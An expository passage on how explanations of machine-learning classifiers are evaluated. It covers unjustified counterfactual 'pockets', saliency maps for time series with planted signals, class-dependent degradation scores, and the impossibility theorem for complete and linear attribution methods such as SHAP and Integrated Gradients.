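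Nobody can query a model at every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain, a finite sequence of points from $e$ to $a$, all in the same class, in which each point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the next. The points in between are sampled, not taken from the training data. A chain with long steps can jump over a strip where the model decides differently, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small. In the lender's case, the strips of refusals around the square are 2 wide, so no chain with steps shorter than 2 can cross them.

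### The test step by step

Laugel and colleagues' test, Local Risk Assessment, searches for pockets around a row $x$. Unlike the explanation methods, it requires the training data.

1. Find $a_0$, the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in a different class from $x$, and draw a ball around $x$ that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points evenly from the ball and keep those in the class of $a_0$. These are the candidate counterfactuals.
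3. Link all candidates that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance from any sampled point to its nearest neighbour. The linked points form clusters, and the cluster that contains $a_0$ is justified.
4. Sample the shell between $a_0$ and the next nearest case of that kind, and let the clusters grow into it. Continue outwards until every cluster has either reached a training case or stopped growing. If the training cases run out first, the clusters still without one count as unjustified too.

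Step 4 is necessary because a cluster may connect to a different training case, or to the same one by a route that leaves the ball. If $n_U$ of the original candidates turn out to be unjustified and $n_J$ justified, the row's two scores are

$$S_x = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n_U > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad R_x = \frac{n_U}{n_U + n_J}.$$

The approved case nearest to the refused applicant above has loan 1 and debt 4.5, and is at a distance of 3.64. The ball contains the whole empty square, part of the approved region around that case, and a thin slice of the region around the other approved applicant. Widening the search makes the slice justified but does not enlarge the square. With many samples, $R_x$ approaches about 0.47, the square's share of the approved area in the ball.

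The test has two limitations on tabular data. In his doctoral thesis, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, Laugel (2020) notes that a continuous path has no meaning for unordered categories, so he kept only the numerical columns. He also notes that the number of samples needed to fill the ball grows exponentially with the number of columns, and with too few samples the test can miss small pockets.

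### How many rows have a pocket nearby

Laugel and colleagues trained random forests of 200 trees on four data sets: flower measurements (iris), half-moons, Boston house prices, and the COMPAS recidivism data. On the Boston data they also trained a support vector classifier, which draws a smooth boundary, to check that the problem was not limited to forests. They ran the test on the 30% of rows held out from training.

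They then took the rows where $R_x$ was at least 0.25 and checked whether three existing methods returned justified counterfactuals for them. HCLS moves towards the point where the model is most confident of the other class, within a limited distance. Growing Spheres searches outwards from the row until it meets the other class. LORE fits a decision tree to the model's outputs near the row and looks for a counterfactual that changes few columns. The last three columns of the table give the share of justified counterfactuals.

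| Data set and model | Rows with a pocket nearby | Average $R_x$ (standard deviation) | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% (0.04) | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% (17.1) | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, forest | 63% | 16.0% (25.2) | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston, support vector | 29% | 6.1% (13.6) | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% (30.8) | 94% | 94% | 98% |

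An accurate classifier can still have pockets. In an illustration on half-moons, a forest of three trees classified 98% of the held-out points correctly, but one point had a pocket nearby, and HCLS returned a counterfactual from inside it.

The iris percentages for the three methods deserve little weight. An average $R_x$ of 0.05% with a standard deviation of 0.04 rules out any test flower with an $R_x$ of 25%. Even if the figures are fractions (5% and 4%), at most one or two of the roughly 45 test flowers could have reached 25%.

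### Why most counterfactuals still avoid the pockets

On the recidivism data, 81% of defendants had a pocket nearby, but only 2% to 6% of the counterfactuals for the most exposed defendants were unjustified. The figures can differ this much because a single unjustified candidate anywhere in the ball makes $S_x$ equal to 1, whereas an explanation method returns only one point. $R_x$ would equal the chance of an unjustified counterfactual only if the method picked a candidate from the ball at random. For the most exposed defendants that chance would be at least 25%, so the three methods did much better than random choice.

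The pocket's location matters as well as its size. Suppose another applicant asks the invented lender for 2.9 and has a debt of 4.5. This applicant's $R_x$ is about 0.44, nearly the same as the first applicant's. But the nearest approval is for a loan just under 2, at a distance of 0.9, while the empty square is 1.1 away. A path connects this nearest approval to the approved applicant with loan 1, so a method that returns the nearest counterfactual would give the second applicant a justified one, although it would give the first applicant an unjustified one.

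Methods that search further from the original row tend to avoid pockets. In his thesis, Laugel repeated the comparison with random forests on five data sets, using only the search stage of Growing Spheres and a variant of LORE that returns a single row. Growing Spheres returned the closest counterfactuals, at an average distance of 0.90, but only 62% of them were justified. For HCLS the figures were 1.38 and 74%, and for the LORE variant 1.46 and 91%. This suggests a trade-off, because a closer counterfactual is easier to relate to the row but more likely to come from a pocket.

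The thesis also reports more worrying failure rates. On online news popularity data, only 30% of Growing Spheres' counterfactuals for the exposed rows were justified, compared with 46% of HCLS's and 77% of LORE's. On German Credit the figures were 59%, 65% and 100%, in the same order. Growing Spheres' figure for recidivism fell from 94% in the paper to 70% in the thesis, so the results seem sensitive to details of the set-up. HCLS's poor result on the news data also indicates that a model can be confident inside a pocket, and that a high confidence score does not guarantee that a counterfactual is justified.

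### True to the model or true to the data

One objection to calling these explanations bad is that they are faithful to the model. If the first applicant reduces the debt to 5, the lender's model will approve the loan, and if that approval makes no sense, the fault lies in the model. Laugel similarly writes in his thesis that post-hoc methods aim to explain the classifier's decision, not the reality it approximates. When he used Growing Spheres to turn a handwritten 8 into a 9, it returned a noisy 8, which he considered possible evidence that the classifier had learned an inaccurate boundary.

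*True to the Model or True to the Data?* draws a distinction for Shapley values that is also useful for counterfactuals. An explanation is true to the model if it correctly describes how the output responds to the inputs, including inputs that never occur, and true to the data if it reflects relationships in the training cases. A debt of 5 is true to the lender's model, but no approved applicant supports it. Laugel and colleagues want counterfactuals to be true to both, but conclude that no existing post-hoc method achieves this satisfactorily.

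The objection is right about where the fault lies, and it is decisive for developers and auditors, who are looking for defects in the model. A method that avoided pockets would hide some of those defects. The objection is less convincing for the doctor whom Laugel and colleagues imagine using a diagnostic tool. An explanation based on no existing medical case would be useless to this doctor, and possibly dangerous, however accurately it described the software. The doctor also could not tell that the explanation lacked such a basis, because justified and unjustified counterfactuals look the same. Reporting whether a chain exists, and to which training case it leads, would help both kinds of user. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that this requires access to the training data, which outsiders often lack.

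However, justification is only a rough test of whether a counterfactual is true to the data. A logistic regression has a single flat boundary, so every counterfactual is connected to the training cases on its side, and even a 22-year-old with 25 years of service would count as justified. A pocket with no training examples may also be a correct generalisation. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments in which adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to fool a model, also appeared to be justified.

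*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, 2023) describes other methods for making counterfactuals realistic, which add constraints to the search so that the counterfactual stays close to the data manifold and proposes changes a person could make. A counterfactual can be close to the data without being justified. If the lender's empty square had refused applicants on every side, a counterfactual inside it would be close to real rows, but no approval would support it.

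### Which learning algorithms are most exposed

If the model is at fault, the choice of learning algorithm should make a difference. In a follow-up to the first paper, *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) found that it matters a great deal. Laugel's thesis gives the share of test rows with a pocket nearby for five algorithms on six data sets. The table shows four of these data sets and the average over all six.

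| Algorithm | Boston | German Credit | News | Recidivism | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63% | 93% | 85% | 81% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 62% | 93% | 86% | 61% | 54% |
| Nearest neighbours | 25% | 92% | 68% | 73% | 46% |
| Support vector machine | 29% | 76% | 72% | 50% | 39% |
| Naive Bayes | 44% | 27% | 57% | 36% | 29% |

Laugel suspects that forests and boosted trees do badly because they combine many weak models. The lender's model shows how this can happen. Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree contains training cases of the class it predicts, so a single tree has no pockets. A forest's regions are overlaps between leaves of different trees, and an overlap can contain no training cases even though every leaf contains some.

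The recidivism results suggest that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more pockets. The support vector machine had an AUC of 0.82 and the forest 0.81, yet 50% of the support vector machine's rows had a pocket nearby, compared with 81% of the forest's. Naive Bayes, which had the fewest pockets on average, did predict less accurately than the forest on every data set.

Overfitting explains part of the risk. On the Boston data, deeper trees in the forest or a narrower kernel in the support vector machine raised the average $R_x$. But a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training case overfits heavily and has no pockets, because the straight line from any point to the case that decided its class stays within that class. Pockets can appear when three neighbours vote. Two approved cases can outvote a refused one at a point between them, even if each approved case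 is itself classified as refused because its two nearest neighbours were refused.

None of the classifiers in these comparisons was a neural network. Nothing in a network's design prevents pockets. With a single input, the small ReLU network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$$

is positive between 4 and 5 and zero everywhere else, so a model that approves positive scores would approve only in that interval, whether or not the training data contain anyone there. How often training produces such intervals is an empirical matter, and the percentages for forests can't answer it. The support vector machine is probably a closer guide because its boundary is also smooth, but its own results ranged from no exposed rows on half-moons to 76% on German Credit. The test itself needs only the model's outputs and the training rows, so one can apply it to a network without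 modification.

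## Saliency maps for time series

In the best-known test of explanations for time series, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) trained deep networks on artificial series in which they had planted the signal, so they knew which features distinguished the two classes and at which times. Saliency maps for these networks often marked the right time steps but not the right features within them.

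### Series with a planted signal

Each series is a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells, filled with random background values. In a chosen block of cells, the researchers add 1 if the series belongs to the positive class and subtract 1 if it belongs to the negative class. There are ten layouts of informative cells, and seven kinds of background make 70 data sets in all. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, give the exact sizes of the blocks. Three of the layouts are:

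- **Middle Box:** 30 features carry the signal during 30 time steps, which makes 900 informative cells, or 36% of the grid.
- **Rare Time:** 40 features carry it during only 6 time steps, like a brief anomaly.
- **Rare Feature:** 6 features carry it during 40 time steps.

The 2020 paper puts the share of informative cells in the two rare layouts below 5%, but these sizes give 9.6%.

The researchers trained four kinds of network. The first was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. The second was an LSTM with input-cell attention, which gives it direct access to earlier inputs. The third was a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis, and the fourth was a Transformer. They applied ten explanation methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, sampled Shapley values and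 occlusion, which replaces part of the input and records the change in output. They report results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

### Measuring precision and recall

To score a map, Ismail and colleagues rank the cells by saliency and take the top ones until these hold a given percentage of the total. Call this set $H$, the planted cells $I$, and the saliency of a cell $R$. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{H \cap I} R}{\sum_{H} R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{H \cap I} R}{\sum_{I} R}.$$

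Suppose a map gives two planted cells 0.4 and 0.2 and two noise cells 0.3 and 0.1. The cells with 0.4 and 0.3 make up the top 70% of the total saliency, so precision is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and recall is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The researchers repeat this at percentages from 0 to 100 and report the areas under the resulting curves. They also compute both measures separately for time steps and for features.

This recall measure is lenient because a planted cell with zero saliency adds nothing to either sum. A map that assigns nonzero saliency to one planted cell and zero to the other 899 therefore has perfect recall.

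At each percentage, the researchers also replace the cells in $H$ with fresh background values and measure how much the network's accuracy drops. They know how they generated the background, so they can draw replacements that keep the altered series similar to the training data. This avoids the off-distribution inputs that cause problems for such tests on real tables.

### The right time but the wrong feature

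The maps located time steps better than features. Within an important time step, they tended to assign high saliency to nearly every feature, so recall over features was very high and precision very low. In Rare Time, the maps highlighted the six important steps but did not separate the 40 informative features from the other ten. In Middle Box and Rare Feature, many combinations of network and method did not identify the informative features at all.

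The choice of network mattered more than the choice of explanation method. For the LSTM, masking the cells that a map marked as important reduced accuracy about as much as masking random cells. Ismail and others had previously found that an LSTM's saliency fades towards the beginning of a series, so its maps highlight late time steps regardless of where the signal is. TCN maps were better than random but did not clearly distinguish between features.

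Ismail and colleagues then gave the same grids to an ordinary convolutional network, which treated them as images. Its saliency maps highlighted the informative cells. They also arranged the pixels of handwritten digits into inputs of different shapes for a TCN. With one feature and 784 time steps, the maps were readable, but with two features and 392 steps, or 28 of each, they were much harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that saliency maps fail when the input has both a time axis and a feature axis, and they call the exact mathematical mechanism an open question. They don't recommend treating time series as images, because this often makes the model less accurate.

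Part of the reason may be how a TCN reads its input. Its first layer combines all the features of a time step, with the same weights at every step. In the simplest case, this layer computes one number per step, $h_t = \sum_i w_i x_{i,t}$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{i,t}} = w_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_t},$$

where $S$ is the network's output. The first factor depends only on the feature and the second only on the time. If step $t$ matters, every feature with a sizeable weight gets high saliency there, whether or not it carries a signal at that moment. Real networks compute many such numbers per step, so the pattern can vary over time, but all the features of a step still pass through the same hidden values. An image network's filters instead cover small patches of the grid.

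### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Since the maps found time steps fairly well, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score times first and features afterwards. Their method, Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), works on top of any saliency method:

1. Compute the ordinary saliency map of the series.
2. Set all features at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. This sum is the step's time score. Repeat for every time step.
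3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, mask the features one at a time and compute feature scores in the same way. At all other steps the feature scores are zero.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the saliency of each cell.

The table shows the results for a TCN on Middle Box and on Moving Box, where the block's position differs from series to series. DeepSHAP quickly approximates Shapley values for networks, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The last column is the average accuracy over the masking levels, and lower is better.

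| Data set and method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy under masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Box, gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.9% |
| Middle Box, DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.3% |
| Middle Box, SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.0% |
| Middle Box, gradient with TSR | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.2% |
| Moving Box, gradient | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.4% |
| Moving Box, DeepSHAP | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.1% |
| Moving Box, SmoothGrad | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.9% |
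| Moving Box, gradient with TSR | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.0% |

TSR ranks first on every measure, but most of the saliency still falls on noise. TSR also didn't help SmoothGrad, probably because SmoothGrad adds random noise, so its map changes between runs even without masking.

Temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) measures how masking changes the saliency map rather than the output, so it can fail when the map is the plain gradient. For example, a linear model has the same gradient for every input, so masking never changes its map and TSR gives every cell a score of zero.

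TSR's main drawback is computing time. If it masks single features at a share $s$ of the $T$ time steps, it needs about $T + sTN$ extra maps for $N$ features. For a 50-by-50 grid, that is 2,550 maps with every step included and 300 with only the top tenth. A faster version scores each time step and each feature once, over the whole series, and needs 100 extra maps. It can't represent one feature that matters early and another that matters late, because each cell's score is its step's score times its feature's score.

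### Saliency-guided training

The 2021 paper changes how the network learns instead of how one explains it. At each training step, the procedure computes the gradient of the output for every example and replaces the cells with the lowest gradients by random values from the feature's range. It then runs the network on both the original series $X$ and the masked series $\tilde X$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(X), y\bigr) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\bigr).$$

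The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ. Minimizing it pushes the network to give the same probabilities when the seemingly unimportant cells change, and so to keep the gradients for those cells small.

The next table shows how far each network's average precision exceeded that of a random ranking over the ten layouts. Negative values are worse than random.

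| Network | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, guided training | Integrated Gradients, ordinary training | Integrated Gradients, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

Guided training helps the TCN and the attention LSTM. The plain LSTM stays below random, although in a separate experiment guided training removed its bias towards late time steps. Transformers do not improve in precision. The paper claims that their recall improved, but in its averages recall rises for only two of six methods, by at most 0.002, and falls for the other four.

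Accuracy on these data sets stayed at 99% or 100%. However, training needs twice the memory, and on a standard set of small photographs each pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 24. The user must also decide what share of the cells to mask. The experiments masked between 2% and 90%, depending on the layout and network, and with real data nobody knows how many cells are irrelevant. A company with a model already in use would have to retrain or fine-tune it, so the explanations would describe a different model from the original.

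A more recent method, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), assigns Shapley values to groups of features over stretches of time instead of to single cells. In the paper's tests, masking the cells it marked raised the prediction error more than masking the cells marked by competing methods. It also recovered planted patterns well, but according to the paper, this test may favour the method because the patterns had the same group-and-segment form as its explanations.

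### Whether the network uses the planted signal

Precision and recall measure how well a map matches the features researchers planted, not how faithfully it describes what the network does. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network is not guaranteed to use the planted features. If it solves the task using other features, the map can miss the planted ones and still be faithful.

The usual reply is that an accurate network probably relies on the planted signal if nothing else distinguishes the classes. Baer (2026) discusses this argument in *xaitimesynth*, a paper on software for generating time series with planted signals, and warns that it fails when the generator accidentally introduces another difference between the classes, which the network can use as a shortcut.

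Even without shortcuts, the reply is only partly convincing. An accurate network must use some of the planted cells, but it need not use all of them or ignore the noise. If the background consists of independent normal values with standard deviation 1, the sum of nine planted cells in Middle Box averages 9 or −9, with a standard deviation of 3, so a network that uses only these nine is right 99.9% of the time. The lenient recall measure does not penalise a faithful map of this network, because the other planted cells have zero saliency.

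Precision is more vulnerable to the objection. In Rare Time, a network could add up all 50 features during the six important steps, including the ten without signal. The total would average 240 or −240 with a standard deviation of about 17, so the network would almost never make a mistake. A faithful map of this network would mark the right time steps and every feature within them, which is the pattern Ismail and colleagues count as a failure.

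TSR provides some evidence against this reading. It leaves the network unchanged, so its better scores can't come from a change in what the network uses. On Moving Box, masking the cells that TSR marked reduced average accuracy to 84.0%, compared with 95.4% for the gradient. This measurement doesn't depend on where the researchers planted the signal. The gradient maps therefore seem to be at least partly at fault. The comparison isn't perfect, because a given percentage of the total saliency can cover more cells in one map than in another.

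Guided training can't answer the question in the same way, because it probably makes the network respond less to noise, and a method that was already faithful would then score better too.

### Scores that depend on the predicted class

Real time series have no planted signal to check a map against, so researchers usually judge maps by altering the input. A common measure is the degradation score. Researchers replace the time points in order from most to least relevant, then start again from the original series and replace them in the reverse order, tracking the probability of the predicted class each time. The score is the average gap between the two probability curves and ranges from −1 to 1. A good map should score high because the probability should fall early only when the most relevant points are replaced first.

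Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* that this score can depend heavily on the class. They tested two deep convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four public data sets. On one of these, FordB, Integrated Gradients and occlusion had clearly positive scores for class 1 and scores close to zero for class 0. They suspect that the replacement values resemble one of the classes. If the network associates a stretch of zeros with class 0, zeroing the most important part of a class 0 series won't change the prediction, even if the map identifies that part correctly.

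They propose subtracting a penalty for the difference between classes. With two equally frequent classes and the penalty at full strength, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{DS_0 + DS_1}{2} - \frac{|DS_0 - DS_1|}{2} = \min(DS_0, DS_1),$$

so it is simply the lower of the two class scores. For occlusion on the FordA data, with a ResNet and zeros as replacements, the score falls from 0.130 to 0.005. This implies about 0.255 for one class and almost nothing for the other, which the average conceals.

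*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), a second paper by the same team, compared degradation scores with how well the maps matched planted signals. Each series had one variable, 150 time steps and a level shift, pulse, wave or trend at a random position. In class 1 this pattern was either twice as high or twice as long as in class 0. The maps matched the planted window better for class 1 on seven of the eight data sets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 on six of the eight. Across data sets and classes, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

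We can't tell from this disagreement which measure is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a network may legitimately rely on the edges of a level shift instead of the whole window. A network might also recognise class 1 by a strong pattern and class 0 by its absence, and then a faithful map for class 0 need not mark the weaker pattern. But anyone who selects an explanation method by its average degradation score may get one that works for only one class. For a medical alarm, it matters whether that is the class of patients who set it off. Reporting the scores for each class separately takes almost no extra work.

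### Measuring what the network responds to

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject both kinds of test and propose a measure that needs neither ideal explanations nor the model's sensitivity to altered inputs. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep the artificial data but change what counts as the right answer. Instead of using the planted positions, they remove one component of the input at a time and record how much the trained model's output changes:

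$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

Researchers who generate the data themselves can remove a component without creating an unrealistic input. The reference explanation then includes anything unexpected that the network relies on. One study that took this approach tested nine widely used methods on images, tables and time series and reports significant limitations.

This answers much of the objection about planted signals, but the new reference has weaknesses. It uses the same formula as occlusion methods, which gives them an advantage. Its results also depend on how one divides the input into components. In Middle Box, removing one of the 900 informative cells would hardly change the output of a confident network, so each cell would count as nearly irrelevant even though together they decide the class. Removing the whole block would show that it matters, but not whether the network uses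 every feature inside it.

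## A proof that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing

Experiments with planted signals test attributions on particular networks, while a theorem can cover all networks of a given kind. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved such a theorem about what an attribution reveals of a model's behaviour near the row being explained. It applies to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

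### Completeness and linearity

$\Phi_i(f, x)$ denotes the attribution a method assigns to column $i$ when explaining the output of model $f$ for row $x$. The baseline is a distribution $\mu$ over rows, and it may put all its weight on a single row.

A method is *complete* if the attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_i \Phi_i(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\bigl[f(X)\bigr].$$

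A method is *linear* if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. For a model that adds up one function per column, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each column the change in its own function from the baseline to the row, whatever the other functions are.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient or LIME, because the plain gradient is linear but not complete, and LIME's coefficients don't have to sum to any particular value.

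### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a credit score depends on one column, the applicant's monthly card spending $x$, in thousands. The baseline is 0 and the applicant spends 2. One lender uses the model $f(x) = x$. Another uses a network with two ReLUs, $g(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$. The graph of $g$ rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), then falls in a straight line through (2, 2).

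| | Model $f$ | Model $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Output for the applicant, $x = 2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution of any complete method | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient at $x = 2$ | 1 | −1 |
| Output at $x = 1.5$ | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Output at $x = 2.5$ | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With only one column, completeness requires the attribution to be 2 − 0 = 2 for both models, although one score rises with spending at the applicant's position and the other falls. Integrated Gradients computes this value for $g$ by averaging a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second half, then multiplying the average, 1, by the distance of 2.

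Someone who sees the attribution can only guess whether more spending would raise the score. Knowing the score or the baseline score wouldn't help, because those are also the same for both models, though the gradient differs.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a hypothesis test about which of two ways a model behaves when column $j$ changes by at most $\delta$ from its value in $x$. For example, $\mathcal{F}_1$ could contain the models whose output rises with the column in this range, and $\mathcal{F}_0$ those whose output falls. A test $h$ takes the attributions and returns the probability that the user chooses $\mathcal{F}_1$. A deterministic test returns only 0 or 1.

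*Specificity* is the probability of recognising a model from $\mathcal{F}_0$, and *sensitivity* is the probability of recognising one from $\mathcal{F}_1$. Both refer to the least favourable model in the class:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f, x))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f, x)).$$

A user who ignores the attributions and decides for $\mathcal{F}_1$ with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 for any such guess, and to 2 for a perfect test.

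The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must not lie entirely within the neighbourhood, so that the attribution depends on outputs further away. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour near the row with different outputs elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough for this, and networks can compute those. Under these assumptions, if $\Phi$ is complete and linear, every hypothesis test satisfies

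$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

The proof uses the same idea as the card-spending example. It takes a model from each class and changes one of them outside the neighbourhood until both have the same attributions $\varphi$. Linearity makes it possible to match one column's attribution without affecting the others. The test then returns the same probability $h(\varphi)$ for both models, so its specificity is at most $1 - h(\varphi)$ and its sensitivity at most $h(\varphi)$. The two therefore sum to at most 1, and this holds for any test that uses only the attributions.

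Both assumptions can fail in practice, which makes attributions more informative. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the attributions in the example are 0.5 for $f$ and −0.5 for $g$, which have the right signs. If the user knows that the model is linear, they can recover the exact slope by dividing the attribution by the column's distance from the baseline. The theorem is therefore a serious concern for a lender who switches to a deep network, but much less of one for a lender who scores applicants with a linear model.

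The theorem concerns what users can't infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions. Sarpong and Commey misstate it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity without contradiction. The theorem is also separate from *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which deals with rankings of correlated columns.

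### Advice to applicants and tests for spurious features

People often use attributions for *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a different decision. Suppose both lenders approve scores of 2.5 or more, so they refuse the applicant, who has a score of 2. To be approved, the applicant should raise spending to 2.5 under $f$ but cut it to 1.5 under $g$. An applicant who relies on a letter reporting "card spending: +2" would take the same action in both cases, and with one of the lenders this would lower the score.

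Attributions can also mislead about how much a change would achieve. With the model $2\min(x, 1)$, the same applicant has a score of 2, and spending has an attribution of 2. But the score is constant once spending reaches 1, so raising the applicant's spending, or cutting it by up to 1, would not change the score.

Attributions are also used to find *spurious features*, columns that the model should not rely on, such as a patient's identification number. But an attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores a column. With a baseline of 0, the column's attribution in the model $x(2 - x)$ is zero at $x = 2$, as it would be if the model ignored the column, even though the model's output has a slope of $-2$ there. With many baseline rows, an exact zero is less likely, but positive and negative differences can still nearly cancel.

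A non-zero attribution from Integrated Gradients or the marginal version of SHAP, however, proves that the model uses the column somewhere, because both methods give zero to a column that the model ignores everywhere. An auditor who flags a model only when the attribution is non-zero will never flag one that ignores the column, but will miss those that use it and happen to have an attribution of zero. The theorem defines specificity and sensitivity by the least favourable model, so this rule has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, which counts as no better than guessing. The auditor would still be right to act on a large attribution for the identification number.

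Bilodeau and colleagues contrast complete and linear methods with the gradient, which can succeed at questions about small changes. The gradient can mislead about larger ones. If a model's output is $x$ up to 2.1 and falls with slope −1 after that, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 1, but raising $x$ to 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1.2. The gradient is therefore a poor guide for an applicant who can only make big changes, such as paying off a whole loan.

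### Typical models instead of the worst case

Nobody deliberately deploys the least favourable model, so one can instead draw models at random and calculate how often the attribution has the wrong sign.

Divide the distance from the baseline up to the row into $k$ equal stretches, and give the model an independent random slope on each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The attribution is proportional to the sum of all the slopes, but the behaviour at the row depends only on the last one. The two have opposite signs with probability

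$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

which is 25% for two stretches, 33% for four and 40% for ten, and approaches 50% as $k$ grows. With one stretch the model is linear and the sign is always right. The more a model bends between the baseline and the row, the less the total change indicates about the last step.

Trained networks are not random in this way, because the data usually impose some general tendency. If the slopes' mean equals their standard deviation, most are positive, and the error rate drops to about 13% for two stretches and 16% for very many. But a user who ignored the attribution and always answered "the output rises" would also be wrong only 16% of the time. So most of the improvement comes from the tendency, which the user might already know, rather than from the attribution.

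The theorem shows that attributions can fail to improve on guessing, but not how often this happens for the networks that banks or hospitals train. Experiments are needed to measure how far trained networks depart from linearity between a baseline and a typical row.

### Asking the model directly

The paper's practical proposal is to state the question precisely and then run the model on inputs that answer it. For the applicant above, the question could be whether spending up to 0.5 less would raise the score:

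1. Draw random values of spending between 1.5 and 2, and leave the other columns as they are.
2. Run the model on each altered row.
3. Compare the outputs with the original score, and report how often and by how much they are higher.

All of these outputs are higher than 2 under $g$ and lower than 2 under $f$. Bilodeau and colleagues report that once the question is clear, repeated model evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

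The number of evaluations needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. Estimating the share of changes that help to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 385 evaluations for one column, or 3,850 for ten columns tested one at a time. This is many more than the gradient needs, but far fewer than some attribution methods use. Exact Shapley values for ten columns, for example, need about 100,000 evaluations with 100 background rows, because ten columns have 1,024 subsets. A bank can easily run a small network a few thousand times, but an outside auditor may not be able to if it pays for each query or the bank can monitor its queries.

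The procedure also requires more decisions from the user, who must choose the size of the change, whether to change columns one at a time or together, and what counts as an improvement. Changing spending alone can produce an off-distribution row, for example one that conflicts with the applicant's income. A random sample can also miss a narrow range in which the model behaves differently, so it is better evidence that most reductions in a given range help than that every reduction does. Still, the procedure makes the user's choices explicit, while a user who reads an attribution also makes assumptions about the question, usually without knowing it.

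### Differences from a baseline

Defenders of SHAP and Integrated Gradients can reply that these methods were not meant to describe local behaviour. A complete attribution divides the difference between the prediction and the baseline among the features. In the example, both models score the applicant 2 points higher than someone who spends nothing, and spending is the only column, so it receives all 2 points. That attribution is correct, and the theorem does not contradict it. Sarpong and Commey likewise argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as its baseline.

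This reply is correct, and it also limits how people may use the numbers. "Compared with someone who spends nothing, your spending accounts for 2 more points" is true of both models, but it doesn't follow that spending more would raise your score.

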